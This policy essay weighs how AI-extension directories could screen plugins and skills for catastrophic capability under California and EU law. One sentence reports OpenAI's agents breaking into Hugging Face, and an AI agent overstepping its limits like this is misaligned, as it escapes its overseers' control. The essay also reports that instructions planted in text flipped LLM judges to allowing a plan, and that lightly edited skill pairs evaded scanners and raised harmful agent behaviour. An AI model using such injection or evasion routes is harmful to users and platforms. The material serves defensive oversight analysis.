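California keeps adding to the ordinary duties. One of this autumn's laws lets consumers demand that a business delete data it obtained about them elsewhere, as well as data they supplied, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). Another lets injured children or their parents sue over violations of new rules for companion chatbots. The operator of an extension that provides such a chatbot could fall under those rules, though the directory that lists the extension perhaps would not.

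### One attack under both systems

Suppose someone connects ChatGPT to the protein-design server from OpenAI's directory, uses it to design a toxin and kills 60 people in Sacramento.

Under SB 53, OpenAI had to assess the model beforehand as its framework describes, but neither the biotechnology company nor the directory had to assess the server. If the attack was a critical safety incident, OpenAI would have 15 days from discovering it to report it. Whether it was one depends on what the model contributed. If ChatGPT operated software that the attacker couldn't have used alone, that looks like expert-level help with a weapon. If the attacker was a trained biologist and ChatGPT only passed on requests, the exclusion for other software might apply, and OpenAI might not have to report 60 deaths, though it would probably be wise to. The biotechnology company could also file a report, since the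 state accepts them from the public, but SB 53 doesn't require it to.

If the attack happened in Lyon, EU law would require more of OpenAI. Under the Code, it should have tested the model with comparable tools if it could foresee this use, and considered whether the server's arrival undermined its safety report. It would have to report within 10 days of learning that its model had led to even one death, directly or indirectly. The limit is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

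These deadlines help only if the provider notices its model's involvement and reports it. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

Now suppose the attacker found the server on an independent marketplace and ran an open-weight model at home. The marketplace would have no duty to assess or report the risk under either set of frontier rules. If the model's developer had used less than 10^26 operations to train it, nobody involved would have duties under SB 53. The developer might still have duties in the EU, but it would probably learn of the attack from news reports.

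Liability is harder to predict than reporting duties. The attacker would face criminal charges in either place. California could fine OpenAI for failing to report or for breaking its own framework, but not just because the attack happened. SB 53 gives victims no new right to compensation, but it leaves ordinary negligence and product liability law intact, so they could still sue OpenAI, the biotechnology company or the directory. They would have to show that the defendant contributed to the deaths, and each company would argue that the attacker's crime was the real cause. The directory might also rely on Section 230.

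Victims in Lyon could sue under French law, and the Commission could separately fine OpenAI if the company had broken the AI Act. Victims would find it difficult to establish product liability against the server's operator if the software did what it was meant to do. A court would have to decide whether people were entitled to expect checks on customers or blocks on dangerous designs. The new Product Liability Directive applies only to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so a server already on sale by then might come under older rules that are less clear about software.

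### Whether legal exposure explains vetting

The laws make developers responsible for assessing catastrophic risk and give directories more immediate duties over data and illegal content. This doesn't show that directories chose their criteria for legal reasons.

Some evidence supports this. OpenAI's list of restricted data closely resembles the categories that privacy laws and payment rules protect, and its ban on plugins aimed at children under 13 matches the age limit in American law on children's online privacy. The disclaimer in its terms about reviewing third-party applications also suggests some worry about lawsuits. OpenAI responds to laws on catastrophic risk too, as its governance framework shows, but nothing in the Californian and European requirements gave it a similar reason to rewrite its plugin guidelines.

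But most of this evidence is a resemblance between the law and the platforms' rules, which could have other causes. Users want their passwords protected whatever the law requires, and app stores had similar rules long before agents existed. The timing also weakens the legal explanation. Anthropic published its first framework two years before SB 53 made such frameworks compulsory, and the legislature acknowledged in the law's text that major developers already had them.

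ClawHub is the best counterexample to the legal explanation. It began scanning skills only after the malware campaign of early 2026, and privacy and consumer laws were much the same before and after. The attacks are the simpler explanation for the change, though the publicity may also have increased fear of lawsuits. Legal exposure better explains Salesforce's vetting, because its corporate customers have their own data-protection duties and need suppliers who help them comply.

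A directory could also have a legal reason not to look for dangerous extensions, because it can lose its protection from liability if it knows about illegal content. That reason is fairly weak in the EU, where the Digital Services Act lets platforms investigate voluntarily without losing their protection, as long as they act on what they find.

The new Product Liability Directive offers a chance to test the legal explanation. If directories tighten their checks only for European users over the next year, and no new wave of attacks in Europe explains the change, the law is probably the reason.

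## A marketplace check for catastrophic capability, worked through

The laws allow directories to check for more than they require. A directory could check for catastrophic capability in at least four ways: full testing, specialist review, verified access, and referral. Published proposals exist for specialist review and verified access, though most are for biological software, not agent platforms. Full testing and referral are constructed examples, and the worked numbers are also constructed unless a source is named.

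| Design | Who does the work | What it could detect | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full testing of every extension with every model | Model developers, or specialist testers working with them | Jumps in dangerous ability that show up in a computer test | Millions of runs, and more with each new model |
| Declaration and specialist review for a short list of fields | Authors declare, and the platform's specialists review | Sensitive extensions with honest authors, and some with careless ones | Expert time for each listed item |
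| Referral to the model developer | The platform flags, and the developer assesses | Kinds of tool that the developer's own tests left out | Little for the platform, more for the developer |
| Verified access | The extension's operator checks its users, as a condition of listing | Users with no plausible reason to have the tool | Staff time, and delays for honest users |

### Testing everything

Suppose a directory lists 98,440 extensions, the number of skills that Jiang and colleagues collected, and its operator tests each one with ten models. With 30 tasks per extension and three attempts at each, that makes about 89 million runs. At a dollar a run, the testing costs about $89 million, and every new model adds almost $9 million.

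Nearly all of this effort would be wasted on calendar and meeting-notes tools. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025), a risk framework from Singapore's government technology agency, argues against governing agents tool by tool, because many search tools do the same job and a single GitHub server lets an agent do many different things. It sorts agents by their capabilities instead. A tester who followed this advice would pick one or two good protein-design programs to represent the rest. Model developers already do roughly that before a release.

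The results would also be hard to interpret. SecureBio, a testing organisation, expects risky biological ability to emerge along a spectrum rather than at a clear threshold, because real harm also takes materials, equipment and laboratory work (*Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*). If an extension raised a model's score on a computer test by three points, the tester would still have to argue about whether the increase mattered.

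In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) make the nearest published proposal, which is that regulators require tests of high-risk agents before deployment. But their tests would measure how independently and persistently an agent pursues its goals, which has little to do with the capabilities a protein-design server adds.

### Looking for five items among 98,440

An automated screen that reads each item once is far cheaper. If 5 of the 98,440 items are dangerous, and the screen catches 95 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest, it would flag on average 4.75 dangerous items and about 984 harmless ones. Only about 0.5 per cent of the roughly 989 flagged items would be dangerous.

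Even these error rates may be optimistic. *BioFirewall* (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) describes an open-source screen for plans to edit the human genome. It also reports a test in which a classifier caught 72 per cent of protein sequences that stood in for toxins (confidence interval 43 to 89 per cent) and wrongly flagged 1.1 per cent of harmless sequences. A skill is mostly prose, so a screen for skills could do better or worse.

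Security labels give a hint of how many false alarms there could be. *Red Skills or Blue Skills?* (2026) found that the available platform signals marked more than 30 per cent of 26,502 ClawHub skills as suspicious or malicious. Those signals cover much more common problems than weapons, and some of the labels are surely right. But a screen that flagged 30 per cent of the 98,440 items would produce almost 30,000 flags.

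The language models that Ali and colleagues tried as judges, including recent ones from Anthropic, didn't screen sequences reliably. When the researchers planted instructions in the text around a plan, open-weight judges switched from blocking the plan to allowing it. A skill's author could try the same, because the author writes all the text that such a judge would read.

Still, a screen can be worth having even if 99.5 per cent of its flags are wrong. A random item has about a 1 in 19,700 chance of being dangerous, and a flagged item has about a 1 in 208 chance. If a specialist spends an hour on each flag, finding one dangerous item takes about 208 hours, which is time well spent if the item could contribute to mass casualties. But the platform can't reject flagged items automatically, because that would throw out 984 harmless ones. *SkillScreen* (2026), a detector for malicious skills,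 sensibly sends skills with high scores to human review.

The assumption of five dangerous items is harder to defend, because audits of public registries haven't reported any item that would give real help with a mass-casualty weapon. If there are none, the specialist spends 984 hours reviewing items without finding a dangerous one, and probably isn't reading very carefully by the end.

### A shorter list of fields

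Now suppose the directory asks authors whether their extension designs biological sequences, orders synthetic DNA, controls laboratory equipment or attacks computer systems. Two thousand authors say yes, and the directory screens only their extensions. These include four of the five dangerous extensions. The author of the fifth lied or misunderstood the question.

| What the screen covers | Dangerous items caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are dangerous |
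|---|---|---|---|
| All 98,440 items, 1% wrongly flagged | 4.75 of 5 | 984 | 0.5% |
| All 98,440 items, with the rates from Ali and colleagues | 3.6 of 5 | 1,088 | 0.3% |
| 2,000 declared items, 1% wrongly flagged | 3.8 of 5 | 20 | 16% |
| 2,000 declared items, 10% wrongly flagged | 3.8 of 5 | 200 | 1.9% |

The last row is probably the most realistic. Ordinary protein design looks much more like dangerous protein design than a calendar does, so a screen will make more mistakes within the listed fields than outside them. The specialist still has only about 200 flags to read instead of 989, but this shorter list misses the item whose author didn't declare it. The directory could also skip the screen and have specialists read all 2,000 items, which would take one person about a year at an hour each.

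For biology, much of the list already exists. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, published by the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), Carter and Butchello (2026) describe eight categories of tool, such as protein engineering and genome design, and ways someone could misuse each. They sort tools into four risk levels. A tool may belong at a higher level if it was trained on new experimental data, can produce designs unlike anything known, or works across many organisms. The protein-design server, with its years of unpublished laboratory results, might meet all three conditions.

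This partly answers the objection that platforms lack expertise and can't be trusted with sensitive knowledge. A company knows whether its training data is public, and a reviewer can ask about it without learning anything about weapons. Judging the answers is harder. Carter and Butchello want biosecurity experts to help assess a tool's risk, but acknowledge that many developers don't have access to them. The risk levels are also still rough. Jaime Yassif of NTI wrote the month after the framework came out that the organisation still had to define a clear set of tiers and build a platform to demonstrate the idea.

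Authors can lie, and Pandey and colleagues found that among skills that declared any tools, most declarations understated what the skill could do. But a named company has more to lose from lying than an anonymous hobbyist does, and a false declaration would let the directory remove a listing without having to prove that the tool was dangerous.

Offensive security fits the list less well. Most hacking tools are free and common, and model developers already check who gets help with the riskiest work. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes one such programme. Anthropic has another. It leaves tasks like finding flaws in one's own code open to everyone, but its classifiers may interrupt exploit testing. A directory would add little by reviewing another port scanner, though it might reasonably review a service that sells unpublished exploits.

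The list should leave out AI that automates AI research, because the tools for it are ordinary programming tools, and requiring developers to declare them would cover half the directory.

### Telling the model's developer

Referral takes the least work of the four designs when one company runs both the directory and the model. When the protein-design server is submitted to OpenAI or Anthropic, a reviewer would tell the people who assess the models what the server does and how to get a test account. They could then include it in the next round of tests or arrange closer monitoring of conversations that use it.

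An independent marketplace would first have to decide whom to tell. A skill on ClawHub may run on any of a dozen models, so the Frontier Model Forum would be a more natural recipient than any single company. Referrals could also create a commercial conflict, because OpenAI sells its own life-sciences model, GPT-Rosalind, and a biotechnology company might not want OpenAI testing its unreleased product. Limiting the referral to information that will appear in the public listing would avoid most of this conflict, but it would give the model developer less information.

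A safety team might read 20 referrals a month, but it would soon stop reading them if it received 989. Referral therefore works only if something like the short list narrows the cases first.

### Checking the user instead of the content

Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, start from the view that nobody can reliably predict whether a new protein is dangerous. They conclude that companies should ask who is using a tool, much as banks have to know their customers. Their scheme has three parts:

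1. A research institution vouches for the user. The company keeps a list of institutions it trusts and refuses anyone on government exclusion lists.
2. Software compares the tool's outputs with known pathogens and hazardous functions. If a match doesn't fit the user's stated purpose, the output can be held for review.
3. The company watches for patterns over time, and a person decides whether to suspend anyone.

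A vaccine researcher who generates sequences resembling influenza would trigger the second check and pass the review. Someone who had signed up to study mitochondria would need to explain more about why they were generating the same sequences.

Feldman and colleagues also want companies to share lists of users they have excluded, so that someone who loses one account can't simply move to another provider.

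The framework from Carter and Butchello matches the strictness of the check to the tool. At its second level, a working email address and an institutional affiliation are enough. The third adds a video call or an identity document, along with evidence that the user belongs to the scientific community. The fourth adds proof of a specific project. If people can use the tool only through the operator's servers, the requirements drop by one level because the operator can oversee what they do.

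That discount may be too large for an extension. Some experts interviewed for the framework saw hosted access with basic checks as a way to keep language models and other bots away from a tool, but an MCP server is built to give language models access. The framework's checks also assume that the tool is only software, and it warns that tools connected to laboratory robots may need more oversight.

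OpenAI already verifies users in biology, but for access to the model, not the plugin. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, an organisation applies for one of two tiers, each with its own safeguards, and "Installing the plugin does not grant model access." The plugin is free to everyone. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) describes the plugin as a set of skills that connect an agent to more than 50 public databases and biology tools.

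This arrangement suits that plugin. Everything the plugin draws on is public, so checking who installs it would protect very little, and the scarce part is the specialised model. The reverse is true of the protein-design server, because any competent model might be able to operate it and the scarce part is the company's software and data.

### What honest users would pay

Nearly all users of these tools are scientists and defenders, so any check falls mostly on them. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of whether models refuse dangerous biology questions, notes that refusing harmless questions hinders legitimate research. It recommends giving verified scientists with institutional oversight access to some of the restricted material. Verified access partly answers this objection because it lets these users keep the protein-design server.

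It can still be unfair. Experts interviewed by Carter and Butchello worried that legitimacy checks favour rich, established institutions over new or poorly funded ones, particularly in the Global South. OpenAI's academic plan for GPT-Rosalind shows how this happens unintentionally. Only laboratories at American universities can apply, so one in Nairobi would need a business agreement instead. One interviewee also feared that some scientists would avoid identifying themselves in case their research interests made them targets for funding cuts or intimidation.

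The work of verifying users depends on how many there are. If the protein-design company has 300 customers and spends an hour on each, one person can finish in about two months. A professor who put a tool online for free, and whose only programmer has since graduated, probably can't do it at all. Carter and Butchello suggest that research funders pay for shared platforms that would verify users for many tools at once, though these would be expensive to build and maintain.

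Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that a state could get through by setting up a front institution, and that a real scientist with bad intentions would pass every check. The scheme would mainly deter lone actors. That is still useful, because a capable agent helps untrained lone actors most.

### Extensions that never get a listing

Users can add tools and skills without using a directory. They can type in a server's address, write a skill themselves or ask an agent to write one. OpenAI advertises that GPT-Rosalind can turn useful workflows into repeatable skills. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) adds that an agent can discover new tools while it runs, without any change to its program, so a check made at setup would miss them.

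Much of the most worrying software is also beyond anyone's control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study that rated 23 per cent of the highest-performing biological AI tools as having high potential for misuse, and 61.5 per cent of those were fully open source. Anyone can download one of these open-source tools and wrap it in a private MCP server in an afternoon.

As with DeepSeek's planned store, this objection holds for skills and open-source tools but not for a remote service that only one company can provide. To cover customers who never visit the directory, though, its rule has to apply to how the operator runs the service, not just to the listing.

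The host application could cover some of the remaining cases by presenting the same short list of questions to anyone who connects an unlisted server, although a user who controls the host could remove the questions.

### Harmless extensions in combination

Reviewing extensions one at a time can miss what they do together. In October, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Runaway Reaction*, took 4,000 public skills from ClawHub and another marketplace and looked for pairs that were harmful only in combination. They chose eight kinds of cyber harm, such as stealing credentials or installing a backdoor, and selected 70 pairs with complementary abilities for each. An agent then worked with each of the 560 pairs in an isolated environment. The researchers counted a success only if the harm occurred in that environment, regardless of what the agent wrote about it.

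Harm occurred in 27.9 per cent of trials on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 9.7 per cent on GPT-4o-mini when the skills were unmodified and the prompt helped the agent link the two. With plain, benign prompts, the rate was 17.0 per cent for the selected pairs and 3.1 per cent for random ones. Three commercial scanners had passed about 98 per cent of the skills when checking them individually.

After the researchers made small edits to the instructions in both skills, the rates with the helpful prompt rose sharply, to 73.8 and 32.1 per cent, and the scanners still passed at least 92 per cent of the skills on average.

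Neither model is among the strongest, and the harms were ordinary computer crimes, so the study provides no direct evidence about weapons. But the same reasoning applies to a pathogen database, the protein-design server and a tool that orders DNA, each of which a reviewer could approve in good conscience.

Testing every combination is infeasible, since 98,440 extensions make 4.8 billion pairs, not counting groups of three. Comparing labels takes much less work. *When Safe Skills Collide* compared the capabilities of 1,520 skills pair by pair, which makes about 1.2 million pairs. Its crawler had tried to download 5,128 skills, but most of the downloads failed. *SkillProbe* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reduced 2,500 ClawHub skills to standard labels and looked for risky links between them. The high-risk skills formed one large connected network. More than 90 per cent of the most popular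 skills failed the audit, so a directory that rejected everything on that basis would have almost nothing left to list.

The host is a better place to check combinations of tools, because that is where users connect them. The directory could help by labeling what each tool does. If its listings showed that the protein-design server designs biological sequences and that another tool orders DNA, a host could ask for verification when someone connects both, and neither company would have to lose its listing.

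### What the model layer cannot do

The user in the DeepSeek example runs an open-weight model with its refusals removed. Full testing would not affect that person. Referral would warn the model's developer, who could no longer act on the warning. Verified access would work because the server runs the check regardless of which model sends the request.

So verified access is the only design that reaches someone whom no model developer can supervise. It is also fairly easy for a directory to enforce. A reviewer with no training in biology can try to open an account with a free email address and no affiliation, and refuse the listing if the server lets them in. OpenAI's reviewers already connect to each server and run test cases, so they would only need to add this one. Platforms can also pass along applications for access. People who use Claude through another company's product already apply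 for Anthropic's cyber programme through that company.

The directory makes a difference only with operators who want to be listed and would not otherwise check their customers. Nobody seems to have counted these operators, but a survey cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found safeguards of any kind on only 3 per cent of 375 biological AI tools. Many of those tools are probably free academic software with no company behind them, so a directory's conditions would do little to change them.
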